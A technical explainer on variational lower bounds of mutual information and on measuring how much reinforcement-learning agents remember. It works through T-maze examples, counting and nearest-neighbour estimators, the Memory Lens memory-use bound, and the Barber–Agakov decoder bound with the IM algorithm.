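# Variational lower bounds on mutual information and the measurement of what agents remember

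## Agents with memory and the information they keep

Mutual information measures how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. A variational lower bound on mutual information never exceeds the true value, and a computer can raise it by training a model on samples. Such bounds are useful when nobody can write down the probability distributions involved, which is usually the case with photographs, sensor readings and the activations of a neural network. In the study of memory, mutual information can express in bits how much a robot or a language-model agent carries forward from earlier steps.

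### A maze with a sign at the start

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) presents a small memory test that researchers still use. An agent, here a program that receives observations and chooses actions to collect reward, starts at one end of a corridor. On the starting square it sees a "road sign" showing whether the goal is north or south of a T-junction at the far end. The other corridor squares all look the same, and the junction looks the same wherever the goal is. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong turn gives −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 steps, so an agent that walks straight to the junction has to remember one binary fact for up to 70 steps.

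The T-maze is partially observable because the current observation does not contain everything the agent needs to act well. The standard model of such an environment has hidden states, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for which observation each state produces, and a reward. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) write the maze in this form in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. The state $S_t$ consists of the layout (goal up or goal down) and the agent's position. Each layout has probability one half and stays fixed during an episode. There are four observations: Up or Down on the first square, then Corridor, then Junction.

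Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain why such an agent needs memory. If it chooses actions from its latest observation alone, it behaves the same way in every place that looks the same. In the maze, it can either make the same turn at every junction or flip a coin. Either policy is right half the time and gets an average reward of 1.95, while a perfect agent gets 4.

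The agent's past, $Z_t$, is everything it observed and did before time $t$. The past and the current observation, $O_t$, together form the agent's history. The memory state, $M_t$, is what the agent carries forward from the past. It can be the hidden state of a recurrent neural network (a vector of numbers that the network updates at each step), a written summary, or a set of kept tokens. The past grows with every step, while the memory state usually has a fixed size, so the agent has to discard some information.

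An agent's memory capacity is a poor guide to what it stores. Bakker compared three learners. The first used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gated cells designed to hold values over long stretches, and it succeeded in every run with corridors of up to 50 steps. A simpler recurrent network failed at shorter lengths. A table-based learner with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off did worst. The task requires exactly one bit, so this learner had enough capacity. Bakker guessed that it had no gradient linking its eventual reward to the moment when it should have set the bit.

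### Belief

An ideal agent would compute a belief, $B_t$: the probability distribution over the current state given the whole history. Each new action and observation updates it by Bayes' rule,

$$B_{t+1}(s') = \frac{p(O_{t+1}\mid s')\,\sum_s p(s'\mid s, A_t)\,B_t(s)}{p(O_{t+1}\mid B_t, A_t)},$$

where the sum predicts where the action has led, the factor in front of it rewards states that fit the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to one.

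Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look alike. The action "east" works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west. The agent starts with probability one third on each ordinary square. If it takes the action "east" and does not observe the goal, it should give those squares probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such step the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so its belief has become fairly sharp even though it has observed only identical squares.

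The belief is a sufficient statistic for acting well, meaning that it summarizes the history without losing anything relevant to choosing actions. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action, and the next observation depends only on the state that produces it. So, for any plan of future behaviour, the chance of each future reward is an average over possible present states, weighted by $B_t$. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same chances of future reward under every plan, and the agent can treat them alike without losing reward. This holds for a correctly computed belief, but computing it correctly requires the true rules of the environment, which few real agents have.

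A sufficient statistic such as the belief can hold more information than the agent needs. A maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 states before the final turn (51 positions in each of two layouts), and in the noise-free maze the belief puts all its probability on one of them. But a good agent only has to remember the layout, not its position, because it can walk right until it observes Junction and then turn. Bakker already saw this as a possible advantage of learning directly from reward, because the agent may resolve hidden state only as far as doing so increases its reward.

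### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a variable $X$ with discrete values is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)},$$

roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to pin $X$ down. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The maze's cue, up or down with equal probability, has an entropy of 1 bit. If the sign pointed up nine times in ten, its entropy would be only 0.469 bits, since an observer could mostly guess it. The conditional entropy $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after one learns $Y$.

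For a continuous variable with density $p$, the counterpart is the differential entropy,

$$h(X) = \int p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}\,dx,$$

which measures how widely the variable spreads relative to the unit of measurement. It is a slippery quantity. Switching from metres to centimetres adds $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, and a variable spread evenly over an interval of length one half has a differential entropy of −1 bit. Only differences between differential entropies behave like amounts of information.

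The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same values:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P \| Q)$ is the average evidence that one sample from $P$ gives for $P$ over $Q$. It is never negative, is zero only when the distributions agree, and depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. If a coin always lands heads, each toss gives 1 bit of evidence against the hypothesis that it is fair. If the coin is fair, the first tail rules out the always-heads hypothesis, so the divergence in that direction is infinite.

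Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_X P_Y\big) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

The right-hand form is how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, and its value is the same if $X$ and $Y$ are swapped. For continuous variables, $h$ replaces $H$, and the dependence on units cancels.

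Conditional mutual information is what two variables share beyond what a third, $W$, already gives:

$$I(X;Y\mid W) = H(X\mid W) - H(X\mid Y,W).$$

Conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it. Suppose the junction had a second sign that read "obey" or "reverse" with equal probability, and the agent followed both signs perfectly. The agent's turn alone would carry no information about the original cue, but given the second sign, it would carry the full bit.

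The last tool is the data processing inequality. If $W$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;W) \le I(X;Y),$$

so no processing of $Y$, however clever, can add information about $X$. In the maze, if the turn depends on the cue only through the memory state, the turn cannot carry more information about the cue than the memory state does.

Suppose now that the memory state at the junction is a single symbol, up or down, that matches the cue $C$ 90% of the time, whichever way the sign pointed. Before looking at the memory, the uncertainty about the cue is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

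$$H(C\mid M) = 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

so the memory holds 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the cue. The divergence form gives the same answer. Each matching pair of cue and memory has probability 0.45, where independence would give 0.25, a ratio of 1.8. Each mismatched pair has probability 0.05, a ratio of 0.2. The average of the logarithms is $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.531$.

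A memory that is right nine times in ten holds barely half the information of a perfect one. Accuracy of five in ten corresponds to no information, and even a few errors remove much of what a perfect memory holds. Those errors reduce reward much less. An agent that trusts this memory earns 3.59 on average, which is 80% of the way from blind guessing to a perfect score.

The number of bits in memory does not determine the reward either, although it does limit it. For a cue with two equally likely values, an agent whose memory holds 0.531 bits about the cue can turn correctly at most 90% of the time, whatever its policy. Some memories with that much information lead to worse results. A memory that keeps the cue perfectly 53.1% of the time and is otherwise blank also holds 0.531 bits, but an agent that guesses whenever it finds a blank turns correctly only 77% of the time.

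### Why the formula fails on images and activations

The calculation above needed four probabilities, all known in advance. For a camera image or a hidden state, the formula needs the joint probability density of every possible pair of values of the two variables, which nobody knows. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that one typically has samples but no access to the underlying distributions.

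Cutting the range of each variable into bins and counting the samples in each cell can greatly overestimate mutual information when the hidden state has many dimensions. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hidden state of 32 numbers gives $10^{32}$ cells with ten bins per number, and 4.3 billion with only two. If a million recorded episodes scatter evenly over even those 4.3 billion cells, almost every occupied cell contains a single episode and hence a single cue. The hidden state then appears to determine the cue, and the estimate comes out near the maximum of 1 bit, even if the hidden state is pure noise.

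Real activations cluster, so binning does not always fail this badly, but the estimate then depends on where the bin edges fall. Poole and colleagues call the existing sample-based estimators brittle because their settings can change the scientific conclusion, and they note that few of the many proposed techniques scale to the size and dimension of modern machine-learning data. Variational bounds avoid binning by training a neural network to approximate the unknown density, or the ratio of joint to independent probability, which took the values 1.8 and 0.2 above.

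### What is stored, what is relevant, what is used

Even with a perfect estimator, the question "how much does the agent remember?" would be ambiguous. It can mean how much information of any kind the memory state holds about the past. Bakker also ran a noisy version of the maze in which each corridor observation contained two new random numbers. A memory that recorded them accurately would store a lot of information that didn't help at the junction.

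A narrower measure counts only the information the memory holds about the part of the state that matters for the task. In the maze, that part is the layout, and the memory can hold at most 1 bit about it. Relevant information can also become irrelevant. In the Endless T-Maze, an environment from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent moves through a series of corridors with a new sign at the start of each, so it has to overwrite the old cue.

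We can also measure use, which is how much the past changes what the agent does beyond what the current observation already explains. An agent could store the cue's one relevant bit perfectly and still use none of it, because it turns up every time.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* that these quantities can differ widely. They trained policies to imitate an expert that handles an object of hidden mass. The mass never affects the expert's choice of action, and the policy's memory carried at most 0.10 bit during the grasp. When they also trained the memory to identify the mass, it carried up to 8.71 bits, nearly all of it useless for imitating the expert.

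The result also depends on when memory use is measured. In another of their tasks, a robot observes on which side to grasp an object and in which of two slots to place it, then waits. Its waiting action depends on neither cue, so it uses nothing from the past, but it still has to hold 2 bits until the grasp and 1 bit from then until the placement. Similarly, the action along the corridor of the T-maze is "right" whatever the sign showed, so measuring use there would give zero even for an agent with perfect memory.

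Good behaviour does not prove that the memory state holds the cue, either. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can encode what it needs in the pose of its own body. A maze agent in a wide corridor could do the same by walking along the upper wall whenever the sign points up. Its position at the junction would then indicate the correct turn, even if $M_t$ held nothing about the cue. Because the cue would reach the action without passing through the memory state, the data processing inequality would no longer limit the agent's success by the information $M_t$ holds about the cue.

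## Measuring agents' memory by counting and by nearest neighbours

One can measure an agent's memory use without a trained model if its observations and actions take few enough values. One records the agent, counts how often each combination of past, observation and action occurs, and computes the information from the counts. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) did this for game-playing agents. The method needs only a log of observations, actions and rewards, so in principle it would also work on a person or an animal.

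### Looking one step further back

Let $E_k = (O_k, A_k, R_k)$ be the record of step $k$, where $R_k$ is the reward. The past $Z_t$ is then the list $E_1, \ldots, E_{t-1}$. Dann and colleagues split memory use according to how far back the information comes from:

$$U_0 = I(A_t; O_t), \qquad U_1 = I(A_t; E_{t-1}\mid O_t), \qquad U_2 = I(A_t; E_{t-2}\mid O_t, E_{t-1}), \;\ldots$$

(They write $M_i$ for these terms, but here $M$ denotes the memory state.) $U_0$ needs no memory. Each later $U_i$ is the extra information about the action that comes from looking $i$ steps back instead of $i-1$. The terms from $U_1$ on add up to $I(A_t; Z_t\mid O_t)$, the memory use. If the same fact appears in several records, it is counted in the term for the most recent one.

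For a perfect agent at the junction of the T-maze with a 50-step corridor, $U_0$ is zero because the junction always looks the same. $U_1$ to $U_{49}$ are also zero because the corridor squares contain no information about the sign. $U_{50}$ corresponds to the sign and equals 1 bit.

### Counts, and a check against chance

Each $U_i$ is a combination of four entropies. For $U_1$,

$$U_1 = H(A_t,O_t) + H(O_t,E_{t-1}) - H(A_t,O_t,E_{t-1}) - H(O_t),$$

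and the later terms put more records in the same places. So the task reduces to estimating the entropy of a variable with discrete values from a sample of size $N$. The obvious "plug-in" estimate treats observed frequencies as probabilities. It comes out too low on average, because a finite sample misses rare values. Dann and colleagues used a corrected version that Peter Grassberger published in 2003. If value $j$ occurs $n_j$ times, then in nats

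$$\hat H = \ln N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\, G(n_j), \qquad G(n) = \psi(n) + \frac{(-1)^n}{2}\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big) - \psi\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)\Big],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a close relative of the logarithm. (*Memory Lens* prints the formula without the factor $n_j$, which must be a slip: a fair coin would then have an entropy close to $\ln N$.) With $G(n) = \ln n$ this would be the plug-in estimate. The two differ mainly for values that occur once, where $G(1) = -1.27$ and $\ln 1 = 0$, so every value seen only once raises the estimate. In practice the choice mattered little, and three other estimators, including the plug-in, gave very similar results.

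Even with the correction, an estimate from a finite sample can be positive when the true mutual information is zero. To check for this, Dann and colleagues replaced every recorded action with one drawn at random according to how often the agent took each action overall, then recomputed the estimate, and repeated this 100 times. They called memory use significant if the real estimate was at least as large as the 95th smallest of the random ones.

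This test is probably too strict for an agent that mostly follows the current frame, because the random draw also breaks the link between the action and that frame. If a frame occurs twice with different frames before it, and the agent acts the same way both times, the real data show no memory use there. Random actions will often differ between the two occasions and so seem to depend on the earlier frame. This raises the threshold, so the test can miss weak memory use.

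### Forty-nine Atari games

Dann and colleagues trained a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that scores each available action from the screen, on each of 49 Atari 2600 games for 50 million steps. Its input was the last four frames, as greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels. The trained policies chose a random action 5% of the time and the highest-scoring action otherwise. The researchers recorded 10,000 games per policy, each up to 10,000 steps long, and estimated $U_0$ to $U_3$. Terms beyond $U_3$ must be zero, since the network receives no older frames.

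They plot the estimates for each game, showing bars only for those that pass the test, and conclude that memory use differs sharply across the 49 games. In the text, they single out no game and give no values in bits. One would expect $U_1$ to be above zero in Pong, for example, because a single screen shows the ball's position but not its direction.

At one byte per pixel, the three earlier frames amount to a perfect memory with a capacity of about 169,000 bits. A single action can reveal at most 4.2 bits about them, because the information it reveals cannot exceed its entropy and an Atari joystick allows only 18 actions.

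An agent may also make no use of past observations in its input. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, received either the latest sample of a signal or the last 32. The longer window contained enough information to estimate the part of the state that the agents could not observe, but agents that received it were still indistinguishable from the memoryless ones. The study did not estimate mutual information, and it notes that the benefit of stacking past observations depended on the implementation.

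### A lower bound on the number of memory states

Dann and colleagues also prove that memory use sets a minimum on how much memory any agent with the same behaviour must have. They model memory as a device with $K$ possible states. It starts in a fixed state and updates by a fixed rule,

$$M_{t+1} = g(t, E_t, M_t).$$

The device implements a policy $\pi$ if the memory state is as good a guide to the action as the whole past, so that $P(A_t\mid O_t, M_t) = P(A_t\mid O_t, Z_t)$ at every step. The memory capacity $C(\pi)$ is the smallest $K$ for which some rule $g$ achieves this. In principle one could find it by trying every rule, but that would mean checking whether pairs of conditional probabilities are equal, which takes far too many samples outside toy problems. The theorem offers something easier to estimate:

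$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} U_i = I(A_t; Z_t\mid O_t) \le \log C(\pi).$$

The proof is short. Take any device that implements the policy. Memory use is the uncertainty about the action once $O_t$ is known, minus the uncertainty that remains once $Z_t$ is known too. Since the device implements the policy, replacing $Z_t$ by $M_t$ in the second of these entropies changes nothing. Memory use therefore equals $I(A_t; M_t\mid O_t)$. Mutual information is symmetric, so this is also the amount by which the action reduces uncertainty about the memory state, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty that was there to begin with:

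$$I(A_t; M_t\mid O_t) \le H(M_t\mid O_t) \le H(M_t) \le \log K.$$

The middle step holds because learning $O_t$ cannot raise entropy on average, and the last holds because a variable with $K$ values has an entropy of at most $\log K$. The argument works for every device that implements the policy, so applying it to the smallest one gives the bound $\log C(\pi)$.

The same argument applies to a cut at any earlier step $k$. The memory state just after step $k$, together with the records since then, determines $M_t$. So the records up to step $k$ can add to the prediction of the action, beyond everything more recent, at most the logarithm of the number of possible memory states at that point. For a memory made of real numbers, such as a recurrent network's hidden state, counting states isn't useful, and the theorem needs a different form.

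In the T-maze the bound is exact. Memory use at the junction is 1 bit, so the agent needs at least two memory states, and two are enough. In other tasks the bound can be very loose. Suppose a sign at the start lists ten random turns, up or down, for ten successive junctions. An agent that follows the sign needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ memory states after reading it, but each turn reveals at most 1 bit, so the theorem gives a lower bound of only two.

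Averaging over a whole episode makes the bound looser still. In the maze with the 50-step corridor, the agent takes 51 actions and only the last depends on the past, so the average is about 0.02 bits. A stronger version of the theorem still gives a valid lower bound when the calculation uses only the occasions where some condition holds, such as "the agent is at the junction". The condition must depend only on the past and the current observation, so that the full history predicts the action as well within the selected cases as it did before. Selecting the episodes in which the agent went up at the junction would not be valid, because that condition depends on the action itself.

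The theorem applies to a single time step, while the Atari estimates pool all steps, on the expectation that a fixed policy uses its memory fairly steadily. Pooling can raise the estimate because the update rule $g$ takes the time $t$ as an input, so keeping track of time doesn't count as memory. An agent that goes left on odd steps and right on even ones while its observation stays the same needs no memory by this definition, because its action at any given step is certain. In the pooled data, however, its previous action predicts the next one perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. The pooled figures are still valid lower bounds for an agent with no clock, such as a DQN, because it has to remember where it is in the sequence.

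### Why counting fails when every frame is new

Counting requires observations to repeat. Suppose the agent in the T-maze sees through a camera with a little sensor noise, so that no two pictures of the junction are identical. Every observation then occurs only once, as does every combination that includes an observation. All the entropies in the formula for $U_1$ equal $\ln N + 1.27$ nats and cancel. The same happens for every later term, so the estimated memory use is exactly zero. The estimate of $U_0$ becomes $\hat H(A_t)$, the full entropy of the action, because each picture has appeared with only one action and so seems to determine it.

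The estimate for the perfect agent is therefore 1 bit from the current picture and 0 bits from the past, whereas the true values are 0 bits and 1 bit. Recording more episodes does not help, because each new episode has a new picture.

If the junction always looks the same and only the corridor pictures are noisy, the estimate is too high instead, as with binning a hidden state of pure noise. An agent that flips a coin at the junction then appears to use 1 bit of memory. The random-action test reveals this error, because random actions would produce the same 1 bit. It cannot correct the first error, in which the estimate misses the information entirely.

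Atari games are a fairly easy case because they draw the same shapes in the same way and a screen can recur exactly. But a score or timer in the corner makes otherwise identical frames different, and combinations of two or three frames recur less often than single frames. The estimates for the older frames are therefore the least reliable.

Dann and colleagues assume discrete observations and actions. They describe computing mutual information for high-dimensional, continuous observations as the key challenge in extending their work, and they suggest variational information maximisation as a promising approach. This method, which comes from the study of neural coding, replaces the counts with a trained model.

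### Memory that feeds on itself

Counting can also measure how far an agent's next memory state depends on its current one, rather than on the environment. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, mainly using $I(M_{t+1}; M_t\mid S_t)$. They then used partial information decomposition, which divides up what two sources reveal about a third variable, to separate the information that only the memory supplies from the information that requires memory and environment together.

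Ingel and colleagues trained agents to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, 2-1-1. On each pass the environment hid the whole pattern with probability $h$, and when it did, the agent had to continue from memory, an LSTM with 32 units. They trained 30 agents for each of 11 values of $h$ between 0 and 1. The agent's own memory supplied most of the information that memory and environment together gave about the next memory state when $h$ was above one half, and a small part of it when $h$ was lower.

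They also replaced 20% of the visible symbols with wrong ones. Success under this disturbance correlated with the part of the information that only the memory supplied, measured in the undisturbed environment. The correlation was stronger when $h$ was high.

The researchers used a plug-in counting estimator, and to make counting possible they reduced the 32-unit memory to one variable with 15 values. Two successive memory states and one of six environment states give 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 cells, and each measurement used 600 time steps. An agent that has settled into a routine visits few of these cells, but even at this small size, 600 steps leave little margin for reliable counts.

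Conditioning on the environment also makes the measure hard to interpret. A memory that tracked the pattern perfectly and held nothing else would score zero, because the environment's state would already determine its contents. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021) raises a related difficulty. A similar measure gave about 1 bit for small automata evolved on tasks that need associative memory and about 0 for those evolved on a task that does not. The paper warns that the 1 bit probably came from the environment and might shrink to zero if the calculation included more past sensor readings.

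### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between samples instead of bins, since samples lie closer together where the probability density is high. The version by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger finds the distance from each sample to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of both variables, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in each variable separately. If these counts are low, the two variables constrain each other tightly and the estimate of mutual information is high.

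In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) applied this estimator to agents that play Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. They measured how much information the network activations of each carry about the level, the future reward and the action taken between two successive frames. They used $k = 3$ and 4,096 samples, and the observations were images of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers.

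When the actor and critic had separate networks instead of sharing one, the actor's activations held 20% less information about which level the agent was playing and 23% more about the action, while the critic's held 35% more about the level and 48% less about the action. These figures don't measure memory, because the Procgen agents choose each action from the current image alone.

The activations are computed from the observation, so by the data processing inequality they cannot hold more information about future reward than the observation does. Garcin and colleagues report that their nearest-neighbour estimator sometimes underestimates the information in high-dimensional observations such as images, so they capped the ratio of the activations' estimate to the observation's at 1, the largest possible value. Counting fails in the same direction on the past, since it also misses information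 present in a rich input. Measuring how accurate nearest-neighbour estimates are in general requires tests on data where the true information is known.

### State and action in a robot arm

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, went back to counting to measure the information between state and action, which corresponds to $U_0$, for a simulated robot arm that learns to reach a target. The state was the three-dimensional distance to the target, with ten bins per dimension (1,000 cells), and the action was a three-dimensional movement with seven levels per dimension (343 cells). Over 200,000 training steps, the estimate rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while episodes shortened from about 450 steps to about 4. The detailed results come from one of four training runs, and the other three looked qualitatively the same.

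The arm observes everything it needs, so its rise in information is not evidence of memory. The information rises because a well-trained policy's actions depend more closely on what it observes. Each figure also pools all the data since the start of training, so 2.83 bits describes the whole run, not the finished policy.

Part of the starting value may be a counting error, because it was estimated from only 5,000 steps. The state entropy at that point was 3.39 bits, which is what about ten equally common states would give, or 500 samples per state. That is too few to fill 343 action cells evenly, so even an agent that ignored the state and chose actions at random would appear to share about half a bit of information with it. With 200,000 steps and the 22 or so equally common states that match the final state entropy, the same error would be a few hundredths of a bit. Counting therefore probably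 understates the rise, even in a problem with only six dimensions.

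## Lower bounds from a learned decoder

A trained model can handle camera images and hidden states that never repeat exactly, unlike counting, because it can give similar answers for similar inputs. Suppose a neural network receives an agent's memory state at the T-junction and outputs a probability that the sign pointed up. If its predictions on new episodes beat chance, the memory state must hold some information about the sign. The decoder bound converts the quality of those predictions into a number of bits, and the true mutual information is at least that large.

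Barber and Agakov (2003), in *Information Maximization in Noisy Channels*, put the inequality to practical use, and it now carries their names. (The paper also goes by the title *The IM Algorithm*.)

### Deriving the bound

Let $X$ be the variable to predict and $Y$ the variable to predict it from. The true conditional distribution $p(x\mid y)$ is unknown. The decoder $q(x\mid y)$ is any conditional distribution that a computer can evaluate, such as the output of a classifier. Averages run over pairs $(x,y)$ as they really occur together. By definition,

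$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}\right] = H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid y)],$$

with $h(X)$ in place of $H(X)$ if $X$ is continuous. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x\mid y)$ inside the last logarithm splits it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid y)] = \mathbb{E}[\log q(x\mid y)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{q(x\mid y)}\right].$$

For any fixed $y$, the last average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true conditional and the decoder. So

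$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x\mid y)] + \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x\mid y)\,\|\,q(x\mid y)\big)\Big].$$

A divergence is never negative, and dropping it leaves the bound:

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x\mid y)].$$

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) give the derivation in this form in *TIB*, a paper on explaining models that match images with text. They require $q(x\mid y)$ to be positive wherever $p(x\mid y)$ is, because a decoder that gives zero probability to something that happens has an average log probability of minus infinity.

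We can estimate the middle term from recorded pairs alone, and we raise it by training the decoder with a classifier's ordinary cross-entropy loss. $H(X)$ doesn't affect the training because it doesn't depend on the decoder. A poor decoder loosens the bound by exactly the dropped divergence, which we can't compute from samples alone because it contains the unknown $p(x\mid y)$.

The inequality holds for a fixed decoder and the average over all possible pairs, not the average over the pairs used to train the decoder. As with fine binning, a decoder that memorises the cue for each hidden state in its training set reaches the maximum of 1 bit on that set, even if the hidden states are pure noise. The average therefore has to come from pairs not used in training.

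### Two worked examples

Let $X$ and $Y$ be normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Their mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.9^2) = 0.830$ nats. Given $Y=y$, the true distribution of $X$ has mean $0.9y$ and variance 0.19. Suppose that a badly trained decoder predicts a mean of $0.5y$. Its average squared error is

$$1 - 2(0.5)(0.9) + 0.5^2 = 0.35,$$

and 0.35 is also the best variance it can use with that slope. The entropy of $X$ is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e) = 1.419$ nats, and the decoder's average log density is −0.894, so the bound is 0.525 nats. The missing 0.305 nats is the average divergence between the two normal distributions. A slope of 0.8 with its own best variance, 0.20, would give 0.805 nats, so small errors in the decoder cost little.

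The second example is the maze memory that matches the cue $C$ 90% of the time and so holds 0.531 bits. A decoder that reads this memory and gives 99% probability to the direction it finds there scores

$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.99 + 0.1\log_2 0.01 = 0.32 \text{ bits}.$$

This decoder picks the right direction as often as the ideal decoder does. Its bound is 0.21 bits lower only because its probabilities are too extreme, and it has a log loss of $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits on each miss.

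| Probability the decoder gives to the direction in memory | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.002 |
| 99.99% | −0.33 |

Every row is a valid lower bound, but the last is negative and therefore useless, since mutual information is never negative. Negative values also occur in practice. Barber and Agakov left a few off one of their plots. An overconfident decoder is often easy to repair. Here, refitting one number, the probability, on separate data is enough.

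Sampling error remains even with a good decoder. With 1,000 new episodes, the standard error of the 99% decoder's score is about 0.06 bits.

### The IM algorithm

Barber and Agakov wanted to maximise information rather than measure it. In a noisy channel, an encoder $p(y\mid x)$ turns a source $X$ into a response $Y$. The source could be a bit that a phone transmits and the response a radio signal, or the source could be a stimulus and the response the spikes of a group of neurons. They wanted to adjust the encoder so that the response carries as much information about the source as possible.

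If one writes the information as $H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$, the hard part is $H(Y)$, because $p(y)$ mixes together the responses to every possible input. Barber and Agakov wrote it the other way round, as $H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$. The source distribution is simply given, so only the second term needs a bound, and the decoder supplies it. The IM (information maximisation) algorithm then repeats two steps until they stop helping:

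1. Hold the decoder fixed and change the encoder's parameters to raise the bound.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and pick the decoder, from a chosen family, that raises the bound most.

Expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting models with hidden variables, works similarly. One step updates a distribution over the hidden variables, the other updates the model's parameters, and both raise a lower bound on the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data. IM instead raises a lower bound on mutual information.

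Neither step of IM can lower the bound. If the decoder family contains the true conditional distribution, step 2 makes the bound equal to the mutual information, so the next encoder update cannot lower the mutual information either. With a narrower family, the bound can rise while the mutual information falls.

In their neural-coding test, Barber and Agakov used seven model neurons, each of which fires at random with a probability that depends on 196 input values. They trained the encoder and decoder on 30 images of the digits 1 and 8, then reconstructed each image from 50 samples of the neurons' output. Two images had almost the same code, differing mainly in the firing rate of one neuron, but that difference was enough to give one reconstruction a visibly larger lower loop, as in the original.

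According to *Variational Information Maximization for Population Coding* (2004), most earlier studies of neural populations used a different criterion because mutual information was numerically intractable. A popular substitute was Fisher information, which measures how sharply the response changes with the stimulus. Barber and Agakov argue that their bound is more principled because it holds for any number of neurons, whereas the Fisher approach relies on there being many.

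The choice of decoder family also affects which encoder the algorithm finds. With a linear decoder of constant variance and a noiseless channel, raising the bound amounts to minimising squared reconstruction error, which leads to principal component analysis (PCA), a method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. Barber and Agakov draw a set of points for which projecting onto PCA's line leaves a lot of uncertainty about which point was the source, while projecting onto the perpendicular line leaves none. Finding the perpendicular line requires a nonlinear decoder.

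### When the entropy is unknown

The IM algorithm can ignore $H(X)$ because it is constant, but measuring mutual information in bits requires its value. In the maze, $H(C)$ is 1 bit because the designer made the two directions equally likely. Barber and Agakov also knew the source entropy in their mobile-phone example, where $M$ users each send one random bit at the same time, so the entropy is $M$ bits. This let them compare decoding methods in bits.

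For most variables the entropy is unknown, and the obvious remedy is to estimate it with a second fitted model, $q(x)$. But the average of $-\log q(x)$ is $H(X)$ plus the divergence between the true distribution and the model, so it is never too small. The estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(x\mid y)] - \mathbb{E}[\log q(x)] = I(X;Y) - \text{decoder gap} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big),$$

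with one error pushing it down and the other pushing it up. It is no longer a bound in either direction.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) nevertheless recommends this "difference of entropies". McAllester and Stratos tested it on Gaussian pairs with 128 dimensions. The estimate was 4.19 nats when the true value was 4.13, and 104.18 when it was 106.29. These are best-case results, because they tuned each estimator's settings to match the known answer as closely as possible. On real text, they estimated 120.34 bits between related news articles and −2.38 bits between randomly paired articles, for which the true value should be about zero.

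Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, fit both models with a single normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a complicated distribution into a Gaussian so that its density is easy to compute. The network models $X$ given $Y$ when all its connections are active, and $X$ alone when the connections from $Y$ are switched off. Two unrelated models can make very different errors in their entropy estimates. Training both models together should make the errors more alike, so that they partly cancel, but the result is still not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

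The error can be large when the second model is crude. For example, a robot gripper's command might be +1 (open) or −1 (close) with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, while a memory records which command was sent. The true information is 1 bit. A Gaussian fitted to all the commands has variance 1.0001 and spreads its probability over values that almost never occur. A decoder given the memory has variance 0.0001, so the estimate is $\tfrac12\log_2(1.0001/0.0001) \approx 6.6$ bits.

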